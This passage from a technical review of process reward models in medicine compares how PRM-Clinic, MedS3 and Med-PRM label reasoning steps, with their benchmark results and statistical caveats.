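The full note now scores much higher than the short one. If the PRM had missed the omission and given the short note 0.9 for completeness, the short note would have scored higher, 0.66 to 0.53. With the product rule, the completeness steps are the main protection against long, thorough notes scoring below shorter, incomplete ones.

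### Results on 80 dialogues

The two main tests use the same 80 ACI-BENCH dialogues. In the first, the PRM must pick the clean note from among damaged copies of it. In the second, it must pick the note physicians preferred out of three. The notes in both tests come from LLaMA-Clinic, a 13-billion-parameter model the team had trained earlier, while the PRM was trained only on Gemini's notes. This is a fairly small change of source, since LLaMA-Clinic was trained to write notes with Gemini 1.0 Pro as its teacher.

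| Method | Picks the clean note | Picks the preferred note |
|---|---|---|
| PRM, product of step scores | 98.8% (79 of 80) | 56.2% (45 of 80) |
| Same checkpoint used as an ORM | 98.8% (79) | 51.2% (41) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge | 93.8% (75) | 50.0% (40) |
| ORM trained without step labels | 70.0% (56) | 37.5% (30) |
| Guessing | about 12% | 33% |

The figure for guessing in the first column assumes that the test, like the training data, averages 7.6 damaged copies per case.

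On the preference test, the PRM succeeded on 45 of 80 dialogues (56.2%), five more than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The 95% confidence interval for the PRM's accuracy is about 45% to 67%, which rules out guessing but includes Gemini's 50%. Wang and colleagues compared 14 training set-ups, whose preference accuracy ranged from 35.0% to 56.2%, and for each one reported the checkpoint that did best on this same test. The best of so many results is usually partly due to luck, so 56.2% probably overstates how well the PRM would do on 80 new dialogues. A later revision added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini as judges. Of all the judges, none of which is a current model, o3-mini came closest to the PRM, but Wang and colleagues report that the PRM stayed ahead.

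The two ORMs were trained on different labels. One is the PRM itself, using only its score at the end-of-note step. It matches the product rule at finding the clean note and gets four fewer cases right on preference. The other was trained on the same notes with only the last label of each, and it does far worse on both tests. Its 37.5% on preference is hardly distinguishable from guessing. Training on step labels therefore helped a great deal, even when only the final score was used.

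Reading the individual step scores afterwards added less. The end-of-note score identified the clean note more often than the product of the step scores in ten of the 14 set-ups, equally often in two and less often in two. The product did better on preference in all 14, but the team had chosen checkpoints for the product's preference accuracy, which biased that comparison in its favour.

The choice of rule for combining scores also mattered on preference:

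| Rule | Preferred note |
|---|---|
| Product | 56.2% |
| Mean | 55.0% |
| End-of-note score only | 51.2% |
| Geometric mean | 50.0% |
| Minimum | 45.0% |
| Sum | 37.5% |

For a note with $n$ steps, the geometric mean is the $n$-th root of the product, so the two rules differ only in that the product penalises long notes. The geometric mean gets five fewer cases right than the product, and the sum, which favours long notes, does little better than guessing. Perhaps these physicians preferred shorter notes, or perhaps LLaMA-Clinic's longer notes contained more mistakes. But the evidence for either explanation is weak, because the ordinary mean does nearly as well as the product without penalising length.

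Unexpectedly, the loss function that only counts step labels, the one used to introduce PRMs above, gave the worst results. The team also tried counting the model's predictions of other words in the training text:

| What the loss counts | Clean note | Preferred note |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 77.5% | 37.5% |
| Step labels and step markers | 90.0% | 48.8% |
| Everything, dialogue included | 95.0% | 46.2% |
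| The note, with its labels | 91.2% | 55.0% |
| The note, with its labels, and paraphrases added to the data | 98.8% | 56.2% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the PRM needs to learn to write notes while it learns to score them, because they hadn't first fine-tuned the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the task. Leaving out the dialogue may prevent overfitting, because the same dialogue appears with every copy of its note that has inserted errors.

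As an ORM, the label-only model found the clean note in 11.2% of cases, about as often as guessing would. The training format may partly explain this. During training, the input includes the true labels of earlier steps, and the end-of-note label is "−" exactly when at least one of those is "−". The model can therefore learn to predict the final label from the earlier ones without using the note's text. At test time, placeholders replace the earlier labels, so this shortcut no longer works. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other loss functions allow the same shortcut but produce ORMs that find the clean note more than 90% of the time.

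### What predicted a good choice

The team also tested which of the two tests better predicts whether a PRM will select good notes in practice. They used LLaMA-Clinic to generate 2,000 notes for each of 40 further dialogues, at a range of sampling temperatures, and used several PRM checkpoints to select one note each from every set of 2,000. Nine physicians then compared the selected notes in pairs without knowing which checkpoint had selected which. At least three physicians voted in each comparison.

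| What differs between the two checkpoints | Clean-note accuracy | Preferred-note accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both test scores | 98.8% against 86.2% | 56.2% against 33.8% |
| Preference score only | 91.2% for both | 55.0% against 43.8% |
| Clean-note score only | 96.2% against 86.2% | 45.0% for both |

The physicians favoured the choices of the stronger checkpoint in all three comparisons, and the preference score seemed to matter more than the clean-note score. Each row compares only one pair of checkpoints, which may also differ in ways that neither test measures. Every comparison is between two PRMs, so the study does not estimate how much better a chosen note is than the first one LLaMA-Clinic writes. That estimate would be more useful to a hospital deciding whether to generate 2,000 notes per visit, or even ten.

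### Why finding inserted errors is easier than choosing a note

One training set-up found the clean note 98.8% of the time but the preferred note only 43.8% of the time, while another did worse on clean notes (91.2%) and better on preferred notes (55.0%). The scores on the two tests differ partly because the clean-note test is easy. A damaged note contains 4.8 errors on average (the sum of the averages for the four error types), and a PRM that detects only one or two can still reject it. In the preferred-note test, the three notes sampled from LLaMA-Clinic for the same dialogue resemble one another much more closely, and all three may contain mistakes.

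Physicians also weigh things that the inserted errors don't represent. For the preference labels, three internists picked the best and worst of three notes by correctness, readiness for clinical use and format. They then made small corrections to the winner, including to its facts, so the preferred note could contain what they themselves considered errors. In a separate blinded comparison in the LLaMA-Clinic study, physicians rated the model's notes slightly readier for use than physicians' notes but slightly less accurate. Wang and colleagues suspect that physicians accept small inaccuracies when a note needs less editing. The PRM team also tried collecting preferences from obstetricians and emergency physicians, who often disagreed with the internists about how long a note should be and whether it should be written for colleagues or patients.

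The physicians whose preferences serve as the reference standard may also miss some errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted mistakes. Physicians can therefore prefer a note that contains an error they missed, and a PRM that correctly scores that note lower is then counted as wrong.

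Inserted errors differ from natural ones as well. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) warns that synthetic errors can miss the complexity and frequent context-dependence of real ones. Fox and colleagues at the evaluation company Composo measured a gap of this kind. Their best simple judge, a prompted language model, ranked a note with one added or altered statement below its error-free version 93.9% of the time. On MEDEC, a set of clinical texts with errors labelled by physicians, the figure fell to 82.7%. The judge had no transcript for the MEDEC texts, which may explain some of the drop.

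Omissions are the most worrying errors. They made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in three published audits of scribe notes that Fox and colleagues cite, but only about a quarter of the inserted errors in PRM-Clinic. They are also the hardest errors for language models to detect. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge on pairs of notes that differed by one error. The judges ranked the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, where chance is 50%. When the missing fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note, even the best judge performed at chance.

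At a completeness step, the PRM has to answer the same open question, whether anything is missing, in one token. But Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on deletions, and Fox and colleagues' judges had no such training, so the PRM may do better. The 98.8% figure doesn't show whether it does, because most damaged notes also contain other kinds of error that the PRM could detect instead. A fairer test would use notes with a single sentence removed and nothing else changed.

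Fox and colleagues had more success when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of clean notes, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions. A PRM could do the same by replacing each completeness step with one step per expected fact, but it would need a reliable list of facts for every conversation. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) applies sentence-by-sentence scoring to radiology reports that a model writes from images.

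Neither the PRM's training nor its tests used real patients' conversations. Fox and colleagues also ran their judges on notes from commercial scribes, and none of the cut-off scores they had set on their benchmark worked on those notes. Wang and colleagues call for validating the PRM on real data and more types of error before anyone relies on it. They also warn that if some inserted errors occur mainly with certain diseases, the PRM could learn to give unduly low scores to notes about patients with those diseases.

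## MedS3 and step labels from sampled continuations

Sampling continuations can label the steps that a model actually writes, while inserted errors cover only the mistakes that a team thinks to insert. The method needs no human input except the answer key. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2025) applied it to medicine in *MedS3*, training an 8-billion-parameter policy model and a matching PRM with no step labels from physicians and no larger teacher model. The AAAI conference published the final version in March 2026.

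### Labels from the answer key

The method comes from *Math-Shepherd*. To label step $i$ of a trace, a language model called the completer continues the trace from that step $N$ times, each time until it reaches a final answer $a_j$. A program then compares these answers with the known answer $a^*$. Wang, Li and colleagues define a hard label and a soft one:

$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

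If six of eight continuations from step 1 of the thyroid trace end in hypothyroidism, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. If only one does, the soft label is 0.125 but the hard label is still 1.

To check the labels, the team marked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step, the hard labels were right for 86% of the steps. Sampling more continuations made the hard labels less accurate, because a wrong step is marked correct if any continuation from it succeeds. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew. PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well, so the team used hard labels, which suit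 ordinary language-model training.

Label quality also depends on what the completer has learned. Larger completers produced better labels, and a completer that had not been trained on the test questions produced clearly worse ones. This suggests that medical labels would be least reliable for rare diseases.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Sampling eight continuations from each step of an eight-step trace requires 64 continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains that *OmegaPRM* reduces this number by using binary search to find the first error, which here would take about three checks, or 24 continuations.

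### The tree search in MedS3

MedS3 uses Monte Carlo tree search to build a tree of possible traces for each question. Each node is one reasoning step, and the path from the root to a node is a partial trace. The policy model, initially Llama 3.1 8B, writes every step. GPT-4o wrote only the worked example in the prompt for this stage.

The search started from 8,000 questions from 16 public datasets. Jiang, Liao and colleagues left out questions the policy always answered correctly and favoured those that were hardest for it. They limited questions it never answered correctly to at most a third of the set.

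Each round of the search begins by selecting a node to work on. At each branch, the search follows the child $T$ with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{UCB}_T = v_T + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_{\text{parent}}}{n_T}}$$

where $v_T$ is the node's current value and $n$ counts visits. The second term favours nodes that the search has rarely tried. Suppose that the parent has 10 visits. A child with value 0.6 and six visits scores 1.84, while a child with value 0.3 and two visits scores 2.45, so the search tries the weaker-looking child.

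The policy then expands the selected node by writing three candidate next steps. If the node's value is at least 0.9, the policy writes straight through to an answer to save time. If the node already ends in a wrong answer, the policy can reconsider that answer once, in a step that begins with "Wait".

Next comes the rollout, which gives a new node its value. At depth $k$ the policy answers the question $L$ times from the partial trace, where

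$$L = \max\left(3, \frac{15}{k}\right)$$

and the value is the share of these answers that match the key. In *Math-Shepherd* the completer reasons its way to each answer, but here the prompt asks for the answer directly. This makes rollouts cheap. It could also undervalue a step that only pays off after more reasoning, such as a careful list of possible diagnoses.

Finally, the search updates every node on the path back to the root:

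$$v_k \leftarrow \frac{1}{2}\left(v_k + \frac{\sum_{c} n_c v_c}{\sum_{c} n_c}\right)$$

The sums run over the node's children $c$. For example, a node with value 0.2 whose only child has value 0.4 moves up to 0.3. The search ends once the tree contains at least three correct answers, or after a fixed number of attempts without success.

Three answers are very few for estimating a success rate. If the true rate is $p$, the standard deviation of an estimate from $L$ answers is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/L}$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. Guessing is a separate problem because many of the medical questions are multiple choice.

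| Depth of the step | Answers sampled | Standard deviation at a true rate of 0.5 | Chance that random guesses among five options include the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.13 | 96% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.22 | 67% |
| 5 or more | 3 | 0.29 | 49% |

With three answers, the value can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Two neighbouring steps that both have a true rate of one half will get different values about two times in three. Back-propagation reduces this noise by mixing in results from later steps. The guessing column is a worst case, since a model that is confidently wrong gives the same wrong answer every time. Still, a hard label provides little information about an early step if blind guessing would almost always produce a 1.

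### A label that looks in both directions

Jiang, Liao and colleagues object that ordinary rollout labels only look forward. A wrong step can still lead to the right answer if the steps before it were good, and they do not want a medical PRM to reward such a step. Their "soft dual-sided" label therefore compares a step's value with the values before and after it:

$$y_i = \begin{cases} \left\lceil v_i - \beta \max(0,\; v_{i-1} - v_{i+1}) \right\rceil & \text{if } v_i < v_{i-1} \\[4pt] \lceil v_i \rceil & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

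The brackets $\lceil\;\rceil$ mean rounding up to a whole number, and the team set $\beta$ to 1. If the value drops at step $i$ and has not recovered by the next step, the formula subtracts the remaining loss.

| Values of three consecutive steps | Calculation for the middle step | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2 − (0.6 − 0.1) = −0.3, rounded up to 0 | Incorrect |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, rounded up to 1 | Correct |
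| 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.2 − (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.1, rounded up to 1 | Correct |

In the first trace, the value drops and does not recover. In the second, it drops by the same amount but recovers, and the formula does not mark the drop as incorrect because the team wants the PRM to accept a model that corrects itself. The third shows that a partial recovery can be enough to avoid an incorrect label. The formula always marks a step with value 0 as incorrect. With $\beta = 1$, it marks a step whose value drops but stays above 0 as incorrect exactly when the sum of that step's value and the next step's value is no larger than the previous step's value.

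The label is binary, because rounding up turns any positive number in this range into 1. The word "soft" in its name refers only to the fractional values used to calculate it. When the value does not drop, the dual-sided label is the same as the hard label in *Math-Shepherd*.

This method can also label a plain mistake as correct. Suppose a step ends with the wrong diagnosis, which gives it value 0, and the policy then revises it to the right one in a step with value 1. Back-propagation raises the mistaken step's value to 0.5, so it gets the label "correct". That label makes sense for predicting whether the trace will end well, but someone checking the steps for false statements would want the opposite label.

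The penalty is also sensitive to noise. If three consecutive steps each have a true success rate of one half and three sampled answers, the middle step has a one-in-eight chance of getting value 0, and therefore the label 0, from sampling alone. The penalty raises the chance of a 0 label to about one in four. Both figures ignore back-propagation, which should lower them.

The team chose $\beta$ from four settings by comparing the PRM's loss on held-out data. The losses were almost equal for $\beta = 1$ (0.417) and $\beta = 1.5$ (0.419). Changing $\beta$ also changes the labels, so unless the held-out labels stayed fixed, a lower loss may only mean that the labels were easier to predict.

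### How much the policy and the PRM each contribute

The same trees supply training data for both models. The policy learns from the traces that reached the right answer. In a second round, it also learns by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred response in a pair more likely. Each pair contains two possible next steps after the same partial trace, and the preferred step is the one with the higher value. The PRM learns from the second round's trees, excluding those whose answers were all right or all wrong. Training took 14 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

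The eleven benchmarks include MedQA, MedMCQA and DDXPlus, along with tests of reading research papers, checking health claims, extracting drug doses and choosing cancer treatments. The table shows the average accuracy after Jiang, Liao and colleagues add each part of the system.

| System | Average accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one answer | 58.98% | |
| Policy after the first round, one answer | 62.68% | 3.70 |
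| Policy after the second round, before DPO | 64.63% | 1.95 |
| The same policy after DPO | 68.40% | 3.77 |
| Plain vote over 32 answers | 70.81% | 2.41 |
| PRM's choice among 32 answers | 73.10% | 2.29 |

The policy accounted for two thirds of the total gain of 14.12 points. The paper attributes the other 4.70 points to the PRM, but a plain vote over the same number of answers achieves half of that without a reward model, so the PRM itself adds about 2.3 points. DPO also used the step values directly to train the policy, so rollouts contributed more to the system than the last row shows.

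This split depends on the order in which one adds the parts. After the first round, the policy alone scored 62.68%, while the complete system, which adds best-of-N selection, scored 71.72%. The second round improved the policy by 5.7 points but the complete system by only 1.4, evidently because selection had already made up for many of the weaker policy's mistakes.

The policy's gain also varied widely between benchmarks, and half of it came from two. Accuracy rose from 19.00% to 53.55% on DDXPlus and from 73.91% to 91.30% on drug-dose extraction. The drug-dose percentages are consistent with a test of only 23 questions, in which case the gain is four more correct answers. The policy gained about 11 points on average on the eight benchmarks whose datasets also supplied training questions, compared with about 4 points on the other three. The PRM's lead over the plain vote differed less between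 these two groups, at 2.4 and 1.9 points.

MedS3's main comparisons are between the answer it chooses from 32 candidates and single answers from other systems, such as GPT-4o-mini, which scores 66.52%. MedS3 also tests three medical models of similar size, using voting over 32 answers from each, and the best scores 63.58%. MedS3's policy model beats all of these figures with a single answer. All of the other models date from early 2025 or before.

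The PRM's advantage over voting changes with the number of answers:

| Answers sampled | Plain vote | Best-of-N | Reward-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.11% | 70.06% | 70.06% |
| 4 | 70.01% | 70.71% | 70.24% |
| 8 | 70.58% | 71.05% | 70.14% |
| 16 | 70.81% | 71.56% | 70.12% |
| 32 | 70.81% | 73.10% | 69.63% |
| 64 | 70.85% | 73.65% | 69.62% |

The PRM leads by less than a point with 4 to 16 answers. The lead jumps at 32 answers, the number used for the main results. Jiang, Liao and colleagues describe a steady improvement with each doubling and do not explain the jump.

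The weighted vote gets slightly worse as the number of answers grows, and from eight answers on it does worse than the plain vote. The team attributes this to the PRM giving low scores to traces that reach the right answer through a wrong step, which reduces the right answer's weight in the vote but still lets the single best trace stand out. If so, the PRM catches cases like the invented TSH result, but the team doesn't report checking whether the low-scoring traces contained wrong steps. The PRM might instead be good at recognising the best trace and poor at ranking the rest.

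### Comparing the labels

To test the dual-sided label, the team trained PRMs on other labels and had each choose among the same policy's answers.

| PRM's training labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hard label, looking forward only | 69.98% |
| Hard dual-sided label from earlier work | 70.93% |
| Soft dual-sided label | 73.10% |

The first and last rows differ by 3.1 points, and the penalty seems to account for the difference because the two labels are otherwise identical. The ordinary rollout PRM, which lacks the penalty, does worse than the plain vote over 32 answers (70.81%).

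The comparison may still be unfair to the ordinary label, because MedS3 ranks traces by their lowest step score. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on rollout labels choose better by the score of the last step, and MedS3 does not report that variant. The policy the PRM starts from matters almost as much as the label. With the same dual-sided labels, accuracy fell to 70.31% when the PRM started from the policy before DPO instead of after it.

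### New tasks and the quality of the reasoning

Jiang, Liao and colleagues also tried three tasks from outside the training data: doing medical calculations, answering expert-level exam questions, and confirming rare diseases from published patient summaries.

| Model | Calculations | Expert questions | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.80% | 15.43% | 37.80% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (8B, medical) | 21.97% | 16.04% | 16.20% |
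| UltraMedical-3.1-8B (medical) | 15.19% | 16.12% | 21.80% |
| MedS3 policy | 23.69% | 16.20% | 33.20% |
| MedS3 policy with PRM | 30.66% | 16.44% | 41.20% |

Using the PRM to choose answers added 7 points on calculations and 8 on rare diseases. It added almost nothing on the expert questions, where all the models in the table scored within about a point of each other. The team doesn't report results for plain voting on these tasks, so the PRM's share of the gains is unknown. On the eleven main benchmarks, voting alone produced half of the gain.

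GPT-4o rated the quality of the reasoning in traces from MedS3 and three other models from 0 to 10, and no physician read the traces. MedS3 had the highest ratings, which the team presents as evidence that it hallucinates least. The criteria in the prompt were whether the response is reasonable, coherent and easy to understand. The prompt had no instruction to look for invented facts, and it stated that the final answer was correct. The thyroid trace with the made-up TSH result might score well on all three criteria. Only traces with correct answers were rated, so the models were probably rated on different questions.

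### Sound steps in hard cases

Yun and colleagues raise the main objection to rollout labels, which is that a sound step in a hard case gets a 0 if the model never finishes the case correctly. A bad step can also get a 1 if the model then guesses the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues compared rollout, judge and human labels in mathematics, and splitting their results by problem set shows how much problem difficulty matters. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the PRM found the first error in a flawed solution, and the second is how often it accepted a fully correct one.

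| Problem set | Rollout labels | Judge labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 62.3% / 91.2% | 44.0% / 99.0% | 53.1% / 95.3% |
| MATH (competition) | 35.2% / 71.9% | 33.5% / 94.8% | 48.0% / 90.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 12.7% / 41.3% | 24.7% / 97.1% | 35.7% / 87.3% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 12.1% / 54.4% | 22.3% / 95.4% | 29.8% / 86.3% |

On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on rollout labels was the best of the three at finding errors. On OlympiadBench, it rejected more than half of the correct solutions, while the PRM trained on judge labels rejected 3%. Both PRMs learned from the same 860,000 solutions, so the labels are the likely cause of the difference. The result is consistent with sound steps in hard problems often getting a 0 in training. MedS3 risks the same problem because it deliberately selects questions that are hard for its policy, although leaving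 out trees without a correct answer removes the worst cases.

The dual-sided label addresses only half of the objection. Its penalty can only change a 1 to a 0, so a sound step from which the policy never reached the right answer is still labeled 0. Noise can also trigger the penalty, so the label may reject more sound steps. It does catch some bad steps that would otherwise pass by luck, if they lower the chance of success and the next step does not make up for it. The invented TSH result, however, raises the chance of answering hypothyroidism. If the values before, at and after that step were 0.6, 0.95 and 1, the penalty would not apply, and the invented result would be labeled "correct".

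The 3.1-point gain from the penalty is in choosing answers, and a PRM can choose answers well while finding errors badly, so the gain doesn't show whether the PRM scores steps more accurately. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the open PRMs they examined gave their lowest step score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so their scores often reflected the answer more than the reasoning. MedS3 uses the lowest step score to choose answers, but the paper does not report which steps receive it. Zheng and colleagues cite MedS3 in making a similar point, that developing a reward signal is different from measuring which clinical errors it detects.

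In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues tried making rollout labels stricter by requiring more of the eight continuations to succeed before a step counted as correct, but the PRM got worse at both choosing answers and finding errors. They got better results by keeping a solution for training only if the rollouts and a judge model agreed on where its first error was. About 40% of the data passed this filter, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

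Other work keeps the rollouts but tries to use them better. *SCAN* (2025) treats them as noisy labels and aims to reduce the noise and the computation needed, while *StepWiser* (2025) uses labels grounded in final answers to train a judge that reasons about each step before scoring it. Jiang, Liao and colleagues themselves write that rollout values are not the best way to judge an intermediate step, and they plan to add human evaluation and finer labels. Zhang and colleagues' filter would cost less than human evaluation, but in medicine it would need a judge with enough clinical knowledge to tell a sound step from one that is only plausible.

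## Med-PRM and step labels from a judge that reads medical documents

Yun and colleagues presented Med-PRM at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. To give the judge model more clinical knowledge, they have it read passages from medical guidelines and textbooks as it labels each step of a trace. A sound step can therefore earn a good label even if the policy model never reaches the right answer from it. The PRM trained on these labels also receives passages whenever it scores a trace.

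### From exam question to step label

The training questions are all 10,178 from MedQA's training set, plus 500 each from MedMCQA, PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) and MMLU (a general collection of multiple-choice exams). A language model wrote 16 traces for each of these 11,678 questions, about 187,000 in total.

Yun and colleagues then dropped traces with fewer than three steps or more than nine. They also capped each question's correct traces at two or the number of incorrect traces, whichever was larger. A question with 13 correct and 3 incorrect traces keeps 3 of the correct ones, and a question with 16 correct traces keeps 2. Without this cap, easy questions would fill the training set with steps labeled correct. The paper does not report how many traces were left.

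The next stage retrieves documents, using the question followed by one trace as the search query. MedCPT, a search system trained on PubMed logs, returns 100 passages from each of four collections: clinical guidelines, medical textbooks, the reference work StatPearls and a set of texts on rare diseases. A second MedCPT model reranks all 400 by processing each one together with the query, and keeps the best 32. The PRM has room for 3,072 tokens of passages, plus 1,024 for the question and the trace. All 32 passages would fit only if they averaged at most 96 tokens, so the PRM probably receives fewer.

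The judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, receives the passages, the question, the correct answer and the trace, and marks each step 1 or 0. It is instructed to give a 0 for reasoning that lacks logical coherence or medical evidence, and for an explanation that does not match the correct answer. Labelling the whole training set cost about $20 in fees to Google. Yun and colleagues contrast this with roughly $20,000 for the data behind UltraMedical, but those data trained a model to answer questions, which is a different task. The $20 also excludes the computing needed to write the traces, search the documents and train the PRM.

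Med-PRM is Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned for three passes over the data on a single A100 GPU. It learns to predict the judge's labels from the passages, the question and the trace. The judge could base those labels partly on the answer key, but Med-PRM isn't given the correct answer, so it has to rely on the passages and what it learned in training. A trace's overall score is its lowest step score.

### Four kinds of label for a Graves' disease question

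One MedQA training question describes a 46-year-old woman with double vision and eye pain when reading. She has lost weight, her pulse is 110, her thyroid is twice its normal size and her eyes bulge. The task is to identify the cause of her eye symptoms, which is a build-up of glycosaminoglycans (large sugar molecules that hold water) in the tissue behind the eyes. This happens in Graves' disease, an autoimmune disorder that also makes the thyroid overactive.

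The trace that Yun and colleagues examine chose a different option, overactivity of the sympathetic nerves to the muscle that lifts the eyelid. They show the labels for four of its six steps:

| Step | Outcome label | Rollout label (soft) | Judge label | Physician label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The symptoms suggest a disease affecting several body systems | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. The eye signs are typical of bulging eyes in thyroid disease | 0 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
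| 5. Increased sympathetic activity causes the eye complaints | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. It pulls back the lids and stops the eyes converging, so the answer is E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outcome label is a single 0 for the whole trace. The rollout label of 0.125 is consistent with one success in eight continuations. Step 1 gets a rollout label of 0, although it summarises the case accurately. The judge and the physician agree on all four steps.

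According to one retrieved passage, an overactive thyroid of any cause can pull back the eyelids, but double vision and bulging eyes occur only in Graves' disease, which contradicts step 5. However, the judge also had the correct answer, which was not E, and instructions to reject explanations that did not match it, so it could have rejected steps 5 and 6 without the passage. The example is therefore clearer evidence of a fault in rollout labels than of a benefit from documents.

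A second example is better evidence that the documents help, because it shows the finished PRM, which scores steps without an answer key. The question is about a pregnancy with too much amniotic fluid. Step 5 of the trace blames a posterior urethral valve, but according to a retrieved passage, this blockage stops the fetus from passing urine and so leads to too little fluid. Med-PRM's scores were high for steps 1 to 4 and dropped sharply at step 5, while a PRM trained on rollout labels still gave steps 5 and 6 fairly high scores. But Yun and colleagues chose both examples to illustrate their method, so neither indicates how often it works.

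### The physician check

To test the labels more broadly, the team collected expert labels for 180 steps from six training questions, with five traces per question. Llama 3.1 8B answered three of the questions correctly more than 10% of the time ("easy") and the other three less than 10% of the time ("hard"). Two senior medical students independently marked every step. A physician with four years of clinical experience then reviewed all the marks and settled disagreements.

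| Source of the labels | Three easy questions | Three hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with documents | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Rollouts, soft label | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Rollouts, hard label | 0.70 | 0.31 |

The figures are Pearson correlations with the expert labels. The judge is hardly better than hard rollout labels on easy questions but far better on hard ones. Rollout labels should do worse on hard questions because even sound steps rarely lead to a correct answer. If a continuation from a sound step succeeds 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail in 66% of cases, so most sound steps get a 0. The same effect may explain why Zhang and colleagues' rollout-trained PRM rejected so many correct olympiad solutions.

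The size of the gap is much less certain. Suppose the hard half contains 90 steps. If they were all independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be 0.59 to 0.80 for the judge and 0.14 to 0.51 for the soft label. But steps in the same trace share errors, and traces for the same question resemble one another. Treating only the 15 hard traces as independent gives very rough intervals of 0.31 to 0.90 for the judge and −0.21 to 0.73 for the soft label, which overlap widely. The comparison is somewhat stronger than these intervals suggest, because both methods labelled the same steps. But three hard questions can't represent hard medical questions in general. The check supports the claim that rollout labels can fail badly on such questions, but it supports few more precise claims.

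For yes-or-no labels, a correlation of 0.71 is close to the kappa of 0.69 that Zheng and colleagues report between physicians, though on different steps. A judge could hardly be expected to do much better. However, some of the judge's agreement with the experts is nearly automatic. The experts had to give a 0 to any step that relied on an earlier critical error, and the judge had to reject anything that did not match the answer key, so both rules lead to a 0 for the last step of most wrong traces. The check also covers only the judge's labels, not the scores of the trained PRM, which does not have the answer key.

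### How much of the accuracy comes from voting

Yun and colleagues' main result is that an 8-billion-parameter system scored above 80% on MedQA's four-option questions. They sampled 64 answers per question from each of four policy models and compared ways of choosing among the answers.

| Policy model | One answer, on average | Plain vote | Reward-weighted vote | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
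| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.79% | 74.86% | 78.24% | 76.98% |
| Llama fine-tuned on Med-PRM's choices | 67.22% | 75.02% | 79.18% | 76.76% |
| UltraMedical 8B | 67.51% | 75.63% | 79.87% | 76.42% |
| Meerkat 8B | 66.65% | 76.04% | 80.35% | 79.95% |

For Llama, the weighted vote is 9.45 points better than a single answer. Voting alone adds 6.07 of those points, and Med-PRM adds the other 3.38, or 43 of the 1,273 test questions. The split is similar for the other policies, with about two thirds of the gain coming from voting and 3.4 to 4.3 points from Med-PRM. The record of 80.35% with Meerkat, a model trained on medical textbooks, includes 9.39 points from voting.

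The second row shows results for Llama fine-tuned on the traces that Med-PRM ranked highest. Its single answers became slightly less accurate on MedQA, and its average over seven benchmarks fell from 64.76% to 62.86%. With the weighted vote, it scored 0.9 points higher than the original Llama on MedQA. The paper credits the fine-tuned model with a 10.39-point improvement over Llama, but nearly all of that comes from voting and Med-PRM's scores at test time.

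Much larger models did better in the same comparison without any voting. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, o4-mini scored 87.14% and DeepSeek-R1 86.28%, while the best Med-PRM system scored 73.50%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the judge that supplied the labels, scored 87.51% on MedQA alone. None of these models is current. Asking the judge directly would have been better for getting correct exam answers, so the case for Med-PRM depends on the value of its step scores and of a small model that can run locally.

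### Judge labels, rollout labels and documents

Yun and colleagues also trained two PRMs on rollout labels and tested the PRM from MedS3. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks when each PRM chooses among 64 answers from Llama. A plain vote scores 70.03%.

| PRM | Best-of-64 | Reward-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on soft rollout labels | 68.99% | 70.99% |
| Trained on hard rollout labels | 67.49% | 70.64% |
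| MedS3 | 68.79% | 70.91% |
| Med-PRM | 72.39% | 72.67% |

Best-of-64 separates the PRMs more clearly than the weighted vote does. If a PRM gave every trace the same score, the weighted vote would become a plain vote and still reach 70.03%, but best-of-64 would pick a trace at random and average about 65%. In best-of-64, all three rollout-based PRMs did better than random choice but worse than a plain vote. Only Med-PRM beat the plain vote in both best-of-64 and the weighted vote. Its advantage varied by benchmark, and on the recall-heavy MedMCQA its best-of-64 accuracy only matched the plain vote's 63.40%.

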